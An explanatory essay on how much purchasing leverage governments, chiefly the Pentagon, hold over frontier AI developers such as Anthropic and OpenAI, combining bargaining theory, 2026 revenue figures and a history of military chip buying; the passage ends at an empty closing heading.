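# How much purchasing leverage governments hold over frontier AI developers

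## What purchasing leverage is and how it works

Purchasing leverage is a buyer's ability to change a supplier's conduct by offering business, withholding it or attaching conditions to it. Governments are very large buyers, and they have long set conditions that have little to do with the goods they buy, such as whom a contractor hires or where it invests. In the 2020s they began to buy from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. These companies earn nearly all their money from other customers and set their own terms of sale. For example, a developer's usage policy may forbid mass surveillance or weapons that pick and attack targets with no human involved. A government that wants to remove or add such a restriction can offer its business or threaten to take it away, as the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon)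 did with Anthropic in early 2026.

### Bargaining power as a comparison of losses

A large government can still have little power over a particular company. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power is a property of a relationship, not of one party, and that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A controls, and shrinks with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account what B would lose by switching. A home builder depends heavily on a bank if he badly wants the house and no other bank will lend.

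Power in this sense can exist without being used, and it shows only when one party demands something the other would rather not do. A contract that a developer was happy to sign, however large, is therefore no evidence of how much leverage the government has.

Economists reach a similar conclusion by looking at each party's outside option, meaning what it can do if the talks fail. Bargaining power then depends on how much the supplier would lose without a deal compared with how much the buyer would lose. The economist Rasmusen builds a bargaining model on the intuition that whoever has the bigger share of the gains loses more from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough.

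An outside option affects the price only if it is good enough, though. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* analyzes a seller who can trade with one of two buyers, one who values the product at h and another who values it at a lower figure, l. Under the outside option principle, patient bargainers should settle on a price of h/2 or l, whichever is higher. Suppose a government values a service at 100. If the next buyer would pay at most 30, the seller gets 50, the same as if there were no second buyer. If the next buyer would pay 70, the seller gets 70. This prediction holds for one standard kind of equilibrium, but the same game has others, in which the price can land anywhere between 50 and 100. Other customers therefore help an AI developer most when they would buy what the government stops buying. A company short of computing capacity can sell the freed capacity to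 somebody else and lose almost nothing, while a company with spare capacity loses the whole profit on the account.

Purchasing leverage is greatest in a monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer, which can press its suppliers on price and terms because they have nowhere else to sell. Makers of fighter aircraft are close to that position, but AI developers are not. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) points out that private industry pays for most AI development and aims it at civilian uses, whereas federal money and military need drove earlier defence technologies. Bowne, a US military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms of all sizes and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. That appeal is useful, but it gives the Pentagon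 much less leverage than it would have if the firms depended on its business.

The buyer's side of the comparison depends on substitutability, which is how quickly, cheaply and fully the buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's. When switching is costly, the buyer becomes dependent on its supplier, a problem known as lock-in. The Pentagon has often had this problem with aircraft and vehicles. Trope recounts in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that it often bought equipment without the rights to upgrade it, so only the original manufacturer could do the follow-on work and the Pentagon could not seek competing bids.

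How much a buyer spends is a poor guide to how locked in it is. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, stresses that a resource may make up a tiny part of an organisation's costs and still be critical if the organisation cannot function without it. An AI model could take up a tiny fraction of a defence budget and still be the one component that an intelligence system cannot do without for the next six months.

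A buyer and a supplier can depend on each other, which gives each power over the other. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, give the old example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not get car bodies in volume anywhere else, and Fisher Body had hardly any other buyer of that size. The obvious remedy for the buyer is to find and keep a second supplier, as manufacturers routinely do.

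There is some evidence that dependence on government sales makes firms more compliant. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978), the founding book of resource-dependence theory, argued that organizations yield to whoever controls the resources they need, and reported two studies of governments as customers. In Israel, managers were asked how much return they would give up to invest in a development area the government had created. The larger the government's share of a firm's sales, the more its managers said they would give up. In the United States, defence contractors that relied more on government work gave more encouraging replies to women seeking jobs, at a time when the law required contractors to take affirmative action. Both findings are correlations. The first rests on answers to a hypothetical request, and in the second, the influence of government purchasing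 is hard to separate from that of the law. Still, if the pattern carries over to AI, a developer with few government sales should be hard to influence.

### When a supplier gives way

A supplier facing an unwelcome term can comply by accepting it, resist by refusing it while still offering to sell, or exit by no longer selling. The terms "resist" and "exit" draw partly on Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how customers and members respond when a firm or organisation lets them down. They can leave, or they can stay and complain, and loyalty inclines them to stay and complain for longer. Hirschman saw that a credible chance of leaving gives a complaint more force but also means fewer people bother to complain. The same holds for a supplier, whose resistance carries weight when it could afford to stop selling.

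Resource-dependence theory is weak on which of these a firm will choose. Nienhüser notes that Pfeffer and Salancik describe many possible responses to pressure without working out when each one occurs. A simple rule fills part of the gap. A supplier that cares about its expected profit complies when

**cost of complying < lost profit on the sales + (probability of knock-on loss × size of knock-on loss)**

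Knock-on loss is business that a supplier loses with other customers because a government has dropped or condemned it.

A hypothetical company earns a profit of 100 from a government account, and the government demands a change that would cost the company 300. If refusing would lose it only the account, the company refuses, because losing 100 is better than paying 300. If refusing also carries a 30% chance of losing 2,000 in business elsewhere, the expected loss from refusing rises to 700 (100 from the account plus 600 from other business), and the company complies. With 2,000 at risk, any chance above 10% would be enough to make it comply.

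Only the first 100 is purchasing leverage in the narrow sense, meaning what the government can take away simply by buying elsewhere. The company gave in because of the other 600, since the first 100 was not enough by itself. An observer who saw the company give in and knew only that the government was a customer would wrongly attribute the result to the purchase.

Lost sales should be counted as lost profit rather than lost revenue. An account that brings in 1,000 in revenue may yield 100 in profit after the developer pays for the computing power and staff needed to serve it. The estimate should also include profit from every year the developer could reasonably expect to keep the account, which is one reason a small first contract can be worth more to the developer than its price.

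A company's losses from complying are harder to estimate. They include any engineering work, staff resignations, customers' objections to the new policy, and the risk of blame if something goes wrong. Complying can also lead to more demands. Nienhüser, following Pfeffer and Salancik, observes that a firm that gives in teaches others that pressure works. Some founders would refuse certain uses of their models almost regardless of the consequences. The rule can account for this by setting the losses from complying very high, but it could then account for any decision, because someone can pick a number afterwards that makes the choice look rational. To be useful, the estimate has to rest on something other than the decision itself, such as what the company said and did before the government made its demand.

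So far the example assumes that the government will walk away if the company refuses. Suppose that replacing the company's model would cost the government 250, while the disputed term is worth only 150 to it. Carrying out the threat would then leave the government worse off than dropping the demand, and a supplier that knows this has good reason to doubt the threat. The company would lose 700 if the government left and 300 if it complied, so it should hold out as long as it puts the chance of a break below about 43%. The buyer's lock-in lowers the company's estimate of that chance. If the government is dealing with several developers at once, however, it may accept a loss on one to convince the rest that it carries out its threats.

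A firm can also create the illusion that it has already met a demand, which is easier than openly refusing and is one of the responses Nienhüser lists. Buyers often cannot tell, and what a model does inside a customer's systems is hard to inspect from outside. A signed contract is weaker evidence of compliance than a change in the product.

### What a government holds besides its bill

A rough way to distinguish a government's power as a customer from its power as a state is to ask whether a private company that spent the same amount could do the same thing. A bank that spends as much as a ministry can cancel its account, negotiate terms and promise more business later. Unlike a state, it cannot ban a product, withhold an export licence or compel a company to hand something over. Several of the reasons a government matters beyond what it spends fall somewhere between these two kinds of power.

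The prospect of future sales is the form of leverage closest to an ordinary customer's. US contracting officers evaluate each contractor's performance in writing at least once a year, and according to Trope, the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, calls past performance one of the most relevant factors in awarding a contract. A company that stops work over a dispute therefore damages its chances with other agencies too. But the damage has limits. In 1991 the Pentagon terminated General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas's contract for the A-12, a stealth aircraft for carriers, for default. It had few other firms to turn to, and Trope observes that after such terminations it usually still considers the same companies' bids favourably.

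Classified work differs from other government business because the government decides which companies may compete for contracts as well as which ones win them. A developer may value access to this work far more than the early revenue it brings, because the clearances, secure installations and experience keep later rivals out.

Governments also have leverage because their use of a model can serve as an endorsement. Hospitals and foreign ministries that cannot judge a model's security themselves may be reassured that a defence ministry uses it. They may become alarmed if the defence ministry stops using it, especially if the ministry gives a public reason.

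Government terms can also bind companies that never dealt with the government, because a main contractor must often impose them on its own suppliers. The Pentagon is the US government's biggest buyer of technology, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reported that its requirements can become de facto rules well outside military systems. Its decisions can also threaten a developer's sales to other customers. According to the same report, a lawyer for Anthropic told a court in March 2026 that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. This designation, which no private customer can issue, is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can shut the supplier out of government systems and of contractors' government work. Anthropic had a strong incentive to stress the harm in court,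 and the figure counts requests rather than lost revenue.

The last item on the list is the goodwill of a regulator. The government that buys a model may also rule on the developer's mergers, data centres and exports. The developer can have this in mind during a contract negotiation even if officials never mention it, which makes this item the hardest on the list to measure.

### How governments buy AI, and where the restrictions sit

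A government can buy a model directly from its developer or through another company. In a direct sale, the developer is the prime contractor and negotiates with the agency. Very often, though, the model reaches the agency as part of another company's product. A cloud firm may offer it alongside storage and computing in a data centre that the government has already approved. An integrator, which assembles systems from many suppliers' parts, may build it into larger software. The developer is then a subcontractor or licensor whose agreement is with the middleman, so a government unhappy with the developer's terms must either press the middleman or approach the developer separately.

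Leverage also depends on the type of contract. In his study of the Pentagon, Bowne distinguishes two main legal frameworks. Standard procurement contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which is long and contains many mandatory clauses. "Other transaction" agreements, which the Pentagon uses to pay for prototypes, are exempt from most of those rules, so the parties negotiate the terms. Bowne found that AI firms preferred flexible, negotiated and quickly awarded deals to fixed requirements, and he recommended greater use of other transaction agreements. Civilian agencies often use a simpler arrangement, the schedule contract. The GSA agrees prices and terms with a supplier once, and any agency can then order from the list. Because the GSA sets terms for many buyers together, it has more leverage than any single agency placing a small order.

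Restrictions on use generally come from the developer's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do and is made binding by the licence or terms of service. US agencies have traditionally bought commercial software under the vendor's standard licence, so far as it fits federal law and their own needs. A government that wants different terms has to negotiate an exception or write a clause that takes precedence. The broadest such clause is the any-lawful-use term, which overrides the developer's restrictions and lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose. Axios reported that by March 2026 the GSA had put similar language into draft guidance for civilian purchases too.

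Developers can restrict how a government uses their models through contract terms, through training that makes the models refuse certain requests, and through filters that block others. A government may win the legal right to a use, but the model may still refuse unless the developer also agrees to supply a version that behaves differently. A developer keeps more control when it hosts the model and sells access to it than when it installs a copy on the government's machines.

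The contract also governs when a supplier can leave. Under the standard disputes clause, which Trope describes as mandatory in Pentagon contracts that follow the defence procurement rules, a contractor must "proceed diligently" with the work until the dispute is settled. Commercial contracts seldom require this. A developer that has signed such a clause and later objects to how the government uses its model risks a breach if it switches the model off. Its best chances to resist or leave are before it signs and when the contract is up for renewal.

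## What governments pay AI developers, as a share of revenue

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies* lists a ceiling of $200 million for each award, and newspapers often described them as $200 million contracts. A ceiling is the most that a contract may pay. The obligation, which is the money an agency has legally committed, can be far smaller. When the Pentagon first announced OpenAI's award, in June 2025, it had obligated just under $2 million, or about 1% of the ceiling, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

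The Pentagon probably committed more later. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Amendments added items to the Pentagon's purchases, but the government blacked out the descriptions, and the article gives no total for what the Pentagon paid. The public record is therefore consistent with any figure between $2 million and $200 million for OpenAI.

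Even the full ceiling was small relative to these companies' revenue. OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue scaled to a full year, was $10 billion in June 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025). The contract was due to last about a year, so the ceiling was 2% of annual revenue at that rate, and the initial obligation was 0.02%.

### Anthropic's government sales

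The most specific figures for any frontier developer come from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon in March 2026. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters summary of what the company's executives told the court. Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector, expected more than $500 million of annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers in 2026, of which more than $150 million depended on existing and expected Pentagon contracts. Annual recurring revenue is what subscriptions and continuing contracts would bring in over a year at their current level. Ramasamy also said that the public-sector run rate had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that the company had projected several billion dollars of such business within five years.

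Anthropic's total revenue run rate was $14 billion on 12 February, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, an analysis by the market research firm TBR. The public-sector forecast was 3.6% of that, and the Pentagon portion was 1.1%. Both shares then fell quickly because the rest of the company grew. Quartz reported a run rate above $30 billion in the spring, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites $47 billion in May. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion annualized.

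| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's annualised revenue | Public-sector forecast ($500 million) as a share | Pentagon portion ($150 million) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Spring | $30 billion | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| May | $47 billion | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter | $67 billion | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The table holds the March forecast fixed, so it shows what share of revenue the same government sales would have made up at each date. To keep a 3.6% share in the third quarter, public-sector sales would have had to reach $2.4 billion a year. Anthropic had expected it to take several years to sell about that much.

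These percentages are rough because they divide a forecast for some point in 2026 ($500 million) by business the company already had in February ($14 billion). This overstates the government's share if the rest of the company is also growing. Anthropic also had a reason to make the business at risk look large, because it was asking the court for emergency relief.

It is fairer to compare the $500 million forecast with revenue for all of 2026. In February, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, reported that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion that year, which would have put the public-sector share at no more than about 2.8%. Revenue has since grown well beyond that pace. The $16.3 billion in Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion* is consistent with revenue for the first half of the year, since Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*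 puts the first quarter at $4.8 billion and the growth rate Mowshowitz reports implies about $11.6 billion for the second. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion, and the forecast $500 million would be 1% of it.

Using contract ceilings can also overstate the government's share of revenue. TBR calculates that the Pentagon award was worth 1.4% of Anthropic's February run rate, but this compares the ceiling for the whole contract with one year's revenue. Anthropic described the award as a two-year agreement, so the ceiling averages $100 million a year, or 0.7% of the run rate. The share would be lower still if the Pentagon ordered less than the maximum.

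The profit at stake was much smaller than these revenue figures. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. At that rate, $500 million of sales would yield $55 million in adjusted operating profit. Dropping the account would probably reduce profit by more than that, because Anthropic would save on computing power and support staff but would still spend the same amount on training its next model.

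Anthropic published its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Reuters had seen a version earlier that month. Its report, published by Business Standard as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), quotes a warning of possible "material revenue losses" from the government's actions but doesn't give the government's share of revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes a related warning about indirect losses rather than the government's own purchases: the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

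### OpenAI, Google and SpaceX beside the defence firms

OpenAI's government revenue is harder to estimate. TBR cites a rumoured run rate of $25 billion in early 2026, so a $200 million award would be at most 0.8% of that. OpenAI has other government customers, but it sold its main product to civilian agencies for $1 per agency for a year, so wide use by officials may not bring in much revenue. A blog post, *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, charts government shares of 5% for OpenAI and 2% for Anthropic without giving a source. The post puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion, so 5% would be about $650 million, far more than the known awards can account for.

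Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, are large companies with other businesses, and no figure is available for the government's share of revenue from their AI models alone. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a $200 million award can hardly affect its finances. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite services to the US government, so it depends on government money much more than xAI's sales would suggest. Officials could in principle put pressure on the AI business through the rocket business, but they would have to be careful because the government needs the rockets.

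Palantir and Lockheed Martin depend on governments far more than frontier AI developers do. Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies, earned $2.4 billion from government contracts in 2025, or 53.7% of its revenue, according to TBR. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* puts Lockheed Martin's share at 92.5%. A single aircraft, the F-35, accounts for 26% of Lockheed's $71 billion in annual sales, or more than $18 billion. If the Pentagon stopped buying it, Lockheed would have to change its business fundamentally. Anthropic, at its 2026 growth rate, would have made up the lost revenue within weeks if the Pentagon had stopped buying its AI model, Claude, and nothing else had happened.

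### The Pentagon's AI budget and the cost of computing

A government could gain leverage by spending much more, but it would now need to spend a very large sum. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* puts the Pentagon's AI budget at $1.8 billion in fiscal 2025. That entire budget equals 2.7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems. This is a sevenfold increase according to the post, but the new category includes autonomous systems as well as AI, so some of the rise may only reflect a wider definition. Much of the money would go to drones and other equipment that AI developers do not make. Even the whole request equalled only about a fifth of Anthropic's annualised revenue.

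The gap is wider still between the Pentagon's request and what developers spend. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 60 times the request. The request covers one year and the commitments cover many, but if Anthropic paid the sum evenly over ten years, it would still spend six times as much on computing each year as the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomy together.

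Investors and commercial customers pay for this computing, so a developer can train its next model without any government money. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, more than 250 times its yearly public-sector forecast, so it does not need to rush into a contract. But it has made enormous commitments to its suppliers and would be in trouble if something frightened its investors or largest customers. The government's purchases are too small to do that, though its public statements might.

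### Sales that reach the government through other companies

Counting only agencies' direct payments to developers leaves out a good deal of government use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (February 2026) reported that Claude was then the only model available in the military's classified systems, and that it got there through Palantir. A search of federal contracts for Anthropic's name could miss sales like these.

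OpenAI also sells to government through cloud providers. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) notes that the government had approved Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's models for work at the highest classification level. TBR adds that OpenAI later began selling to defence agencies through Amazon's cloud as well. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of an agency's cloud bill goes to OpenAI.

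Anthropic's forecast probably includes some indirect sales. Ramasamy told the court that the $500 million could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defence contractors cut ties, which would make little sense if agencies paid Anthropic directly for nearly all of it. The company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave a larger figure for the Pentagon than Ramasamy, saying that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone were at risk. The two may have counted different contracts or measured revenue differently. If Rao meant $300 million, the Pentagon's share of the February run rate would have been about 2%, not 1.1%.

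Contractors also buy AI for themselves. An aerospace company whose engineers write software with Claude looks like any other business customer, though it may depend on the Pentagon for most of its income. The court found that contractors supplied the government with products that included Claude or were built with its help. Contractors' spending on AI could be much larger than the government's own, and it helps explain why Rao estimated that the government's actions could cost Anthropic several billion dollars in 2026, many times the value of the Pentagon contract.

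A government's leverage from its contractors' spending depends on how much of that spending it can control. Any large customer can tell its suppliers not to use a product when filling its orders, but it would struggle to stop them using the product for other customers. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, claimed this wider power in February 2026, when he said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the Pentagon's formal designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On Amodei's reading, an aerospace company would have to stop using Claude for the fighter jets it builds for the Pentagon but could keep using it for its airliners.

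Adding the missing sales would raise the government's share but not make it large. If indirect sales and the contractor purchases that a government can lawfully control tripled Anthropic's forecast to $1.5 billion a year, the total would be 11% of the February run rate. That is enough to worry any board, but it would be only 2.2% of annualised revenue in the third quarter.

### Whether future sales matter more

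In early 2026, government sales made up a small share of Anthropic's revenue, but that share seemed to be rising. The company's public-sector run rate quadrupled from December to January. If the January rate was no higher than the roughly $500 million Anthropic expected for the year, the December rate was at most about $125 million, or 1.4% of a total run rate that Quartz puts at roughly $9 billion. Anthropic therefore had some reason to value future government sales more than current ones.

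Government contracts can also grow well beyond their initial value. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* cites Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data and targeting platform, whose contract grew from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. Contract ceilings sometimes lead to substantial orders too. The Pentagon placed more than $3.9 billion of orders in three years under a shared cloud contract that TBR values at $9 billion. The clearances that keep later rivals out of classified work take an average of 243 days to process, according to the post. TBR expects OpenAI to gain more from becoming the Pentagon's default supplier than from its first contract.

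According to The Intercept, the 2025 awards also allowed all four companies to receive test data for military uses, briefings on missions and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. A developer can use this information to design products that the Pentagon will want to buy later, which gives it an advantage over competitors that lack the information.

Still, growth in government sales raises the government's leverage only if those sales grow faster than the developer's other business. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, about 27 times its run rate. At the same multiple, the $500 million forecast for government revenue would account for $13.6 billion of that valuation. That is a large sum to risk over two contract clauses, and Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that more than 200 venture investors had money exposed to the dispute.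 But $13.6 billion is 3.6% of the valuation, the same as the government's share of the run rate. The share would have been larger only if investors expected government sales to outgrow the rest.

Anthropic's public-sector sales would have had to grow extraordinarily fast to become a large share of its revenue, because its annualised revenue rose almost fivefold between February and the third quarter. Even if those sales had been on course to reach $5 billion in 2031, a generous reading of the company's forecast, they would have equalled about 7% of its annualised revenue in the third quarter. Their share of 2031 revenue would have been smaller if the company's other sales grew at all in the following five years.

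A better argument for the value of government business is that it is steady. Commercial customers can switch models whenever a competitor releases a better one, and Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with others. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* calls government revenue predictable and politically protected. But that protection failed in February 2026, when the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. The promise of future government sales is a weaker inducement to a developer that has seen this happen, because it should expect that the same administration or the next one could cancel them.

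Anthropic has also shown that it will give up revenue on this scale. In its statement on the Pentagon dispute, it said it had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a sum comparable to its whole forecast for public-sector revenue. That figure is the company's own, and the decision may have earned it goodwill in Washington, so the net loss was perhaps smaller. Refusing the Pentagon put a similar amount of direct revenue at risk and earned it no goodwill there.

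## Microchips: how the Pentagon went from main customer to minor one

A microchip, or integrated circuit, puts many electronic components on a single piece of silicon or similar material. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented it in 1958 and 1959, and for several years the US government was almost the only buyer. Chipmakers then depended on the government in a way that no frontier AI developer has. The Pentagon's share of global chip purchases has since fallen to around 1%, close to the share of Anthropic's revenue that came from the Pentagon in early 2026.

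### Government purchases, year by year

Private companies doubted at first that chips were worth the price. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm in 1960, decided not to use them in its new 360 series of computers. Two government programmes took the risk instead. In 1962 NASA announced that the guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use chips, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile. The figures below come from *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a study of the government's role in the industry, and cover purchases by the Pentagon, NASA, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Federal Aviation Agency.

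| Year | US chip shipments | Government purchases | Everyone else's purchases | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | $0 | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | $1 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | $6 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | $22 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | $70 million | 53% |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | $130 million | 43% |
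| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | $197 million | 37% |

The government figures for the first three years are estimates, and the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) gives 85% for 1963. On either figure, the government's share of the market fell even though it spent more every year. From 1965 to 1968 its purchases doubled, while everyone else's grew ninefold.

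Apollo is the more famous of the two programmes, though Minuteman II soon bought more chips. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, Apollo's guidance computers used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million over several years. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) repeats a documentary's claim that NASA was buying 60% of US chips by the mid-1960s. That is hard to believe in dollar terms, because 60% of the 1965 market would have been $47 million. Apollo's orders probably mattered mainly because they came so early.

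Slomovic's figures for chips stop in 1968, but in her longer series for all semiconductors, including single transistors, the government's share fell from 48% in 1960 to 6% in 1973, then recovered to 12% in 1977. By 2016 the Pentagon accounted for just under 1% of a $333 billion world market, according to *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study*, which Radack, Cohen and colleagues (2016) wrote for the Pentagon. A Department of Defense budget document for fiscal 2018 puts the defence share below 0.1%, perhaps because it leaves out chips that arrive inside finished equipment. Estimates for 2023 in ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* imply a share of between 1.3% and 4.7%, but they include aerospace.

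### What the government got for its money

The armed forces were willing to pay more than other customers for smaller, lighter and more reliable electronics. In the middle and late 1950s, they paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private buyers. High prices for the first chips gave companies a reason to start making them, and the price fell as production grew. For one type of memory chip in the 1970s, the price per bit fell by 32% each time total output doubled, so an eightfold increase in output cut it by more than two-thirds. Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many components had at first cost more than $100, but that industrial customers could by then buy a simple circuit for a dollar.

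Government requirements also changed what companies made. Early transistors used germanium, but the armed forces wanted devices that worked over a wider range of temperatures, and their orders created much of the early demand for silicon. The armed forces also set strict reliability requirements and gave suppliers plenty of feedback, which the suppliers used to make better chips.

The government also had a policy of second sourcing, under which another company made the same chip so that the government never depended on one factory. Suppliers had to share know-how with a competitor, but Slomovic found that they saw second sourcing as beneficial. A new company could reassure its customers by having an established firm make its product too, or could earn money as another company's second source while building up its own sales.

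Under Emerson's view of power, a supplier's agreement to terms it liked is weak evidence of leverage. The 94% share also exaggerates how much the companies needed the government, which bought only 35% of all semiconductors in the same year, 1963. A typical supplier that refused the government's terms could have survived on its transistor sales, though it would have had to stay out of the chip business until other customers appeared.

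Government research funding had less effect on the invention of the microchip than the prospect of military orders. The Army, Navy and Air Force each backed a different approach to miniaturisation in the 1950s, but none produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby built his first one at Texas Instruments without government funding, though the company apparently had military buyers in mind. Some inventors were also wary of the government. Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, told the armed forces about it only a week before announcing it publicly, because it feared they would classify it and keep it for military use.

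### How other customers took over

The government paid for the chip industry's expensive early years, and so helped create the customers who replaced it. Military and aerospace buyers accounted for 50% of US semiconductor sales in 1960 and 10% in 1979. Over the same period, the share for industrial equipment rose from 15% to 37%, and the share for consumer products such as calculators, watches and cars rose from 5% to 28%. Computers accounted for about 30% in both years. These figures exclude chips that companies such as IBM made for their own use, so the true military share was lower.

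The Pentagon had also become an awkward customer. It needed chips that could withstand heat and radiation, wanted the same model for the whole life of a weapon, and placed orders whose size was hard to predict. Chipmakers assigned their engineers to the larger market, and by the late 1970s several big defence contractors were so frustrated that they built their own chip factories.

In 1979 the Pentagon began paying for the advanced chips it could no longer get from the market. The cost of this programme, Very High Speed Integrated Circuits, grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. Intel refused from the start to take part. Other commercial chipmakers did not bid because they disliked the specialised designs and the possible security restrictions. The companies that joined put in about $300 million of their own money, then found that the Pentagon wanted to limit their commercial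 use of the technology while spreading it among their rivals. IBM avoided this by combining the new chips with proprietary technology, which the Pentagon could not force it to share.

Slomovic reported in 1988 that only one aircraft was receiving the new chips. The Pentagon ended the programme in 1990, and by then commercial technology had overtaken it. The National Academies credit the programme with important contributions to chip-design software, but it did not restore the Pentagon's influence over what the industry made.

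Large-scale manufacturing later made small orders even less attractive to chipmakers. Radack and colleagues, who visited chip companies and interviewed their staff, explain that a leading-edge factory processes at least 30,000 silicon wafers a month in batches of 25. A batch can yield about 100,000 small chips, far more than most Pentagon programmes need but less than a thousandth of the factory's monthly output. Switching products can require resetting equipment, so the factory gives priority to customers who order huge quantities of one design.

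From 2004 the Pentagon paid IBM for access to advanced chips from a secure supply chain. By August 2014 it had accredited 64 trusted suppliers, but only IBM offered the leading-edge technology it needed. Two months later, despite the Pentagon's orders, IBM announced that it would hand its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States. GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from Congress's audit agency, concluded that the Pentagon's requirements had "very little influence on the commercial market".

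According to ORF America, GlobalFoundries later gave up making some of its most advanced chips in favour of producing older types in high volume. The Pentagon stayed with the company anyway. Shen's *GF secures US$3.1 billion, 10-year contract from US government* reports an initial award of $17.3 million under a contract worth up to $3.1 billion.

### The Perry memorandum and commercial buying

The Pentagon eventually decided to adapt to the commercial market. The Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), a memorandum issued by the defence secretary, William Perry, on 29 June, reversed the usual order of preference. Officials now had to specify what a product should do and leave the design to the supplier. If that was impractical, they had to use a civilian standard. They could use a military specification only "as a last resort", and generally needed a senior official's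 waiver to do so.

Perry argued that the Pentagon could not afford to maintain a separate defence industry and could not do without the advances that commercial companies were making every week. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) reported that officials expected to save close to $1 billion a year. They had first planned to apply the change only to new contracts, but extended it to existing ones once they realised that most of the money was there.

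Congress wrote a similar preference into law for all agencies. Federal News Network's *Buying commercial in DoD* describes acts of 1994 and 1996 under which agencies had to write their requirements, wherever possible, so that products already on the market could meet them. Contracting officers had to check the market for such products.

Under these reforms, the Pentagon gained better access to technology but lost some of its control over it. A customer that buys a standard product has little say in its design and usually accepts the supplier's standard licence. The policy therefore helped bring software vendors' restrictions on use into government contracts, although Perry was concerned with technical standards and cost.

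The Pentagon also became a less important funder of chip research. Government users paid for almost half of US semiconductor research in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the National Academies. In 2023, US chip companies spent $60.2 billion on research and development. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion over the 14 years to 2005 on new ways of printing circuits onto silicon. That work was valuable, but chipmakers told Radack's team that research funding alone would not get the Pentagon better access to their production lines. They advised it to pool orders across the armed services and behave like a commercial customer.

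### Why the Pentagon is still the main buyer of weapons

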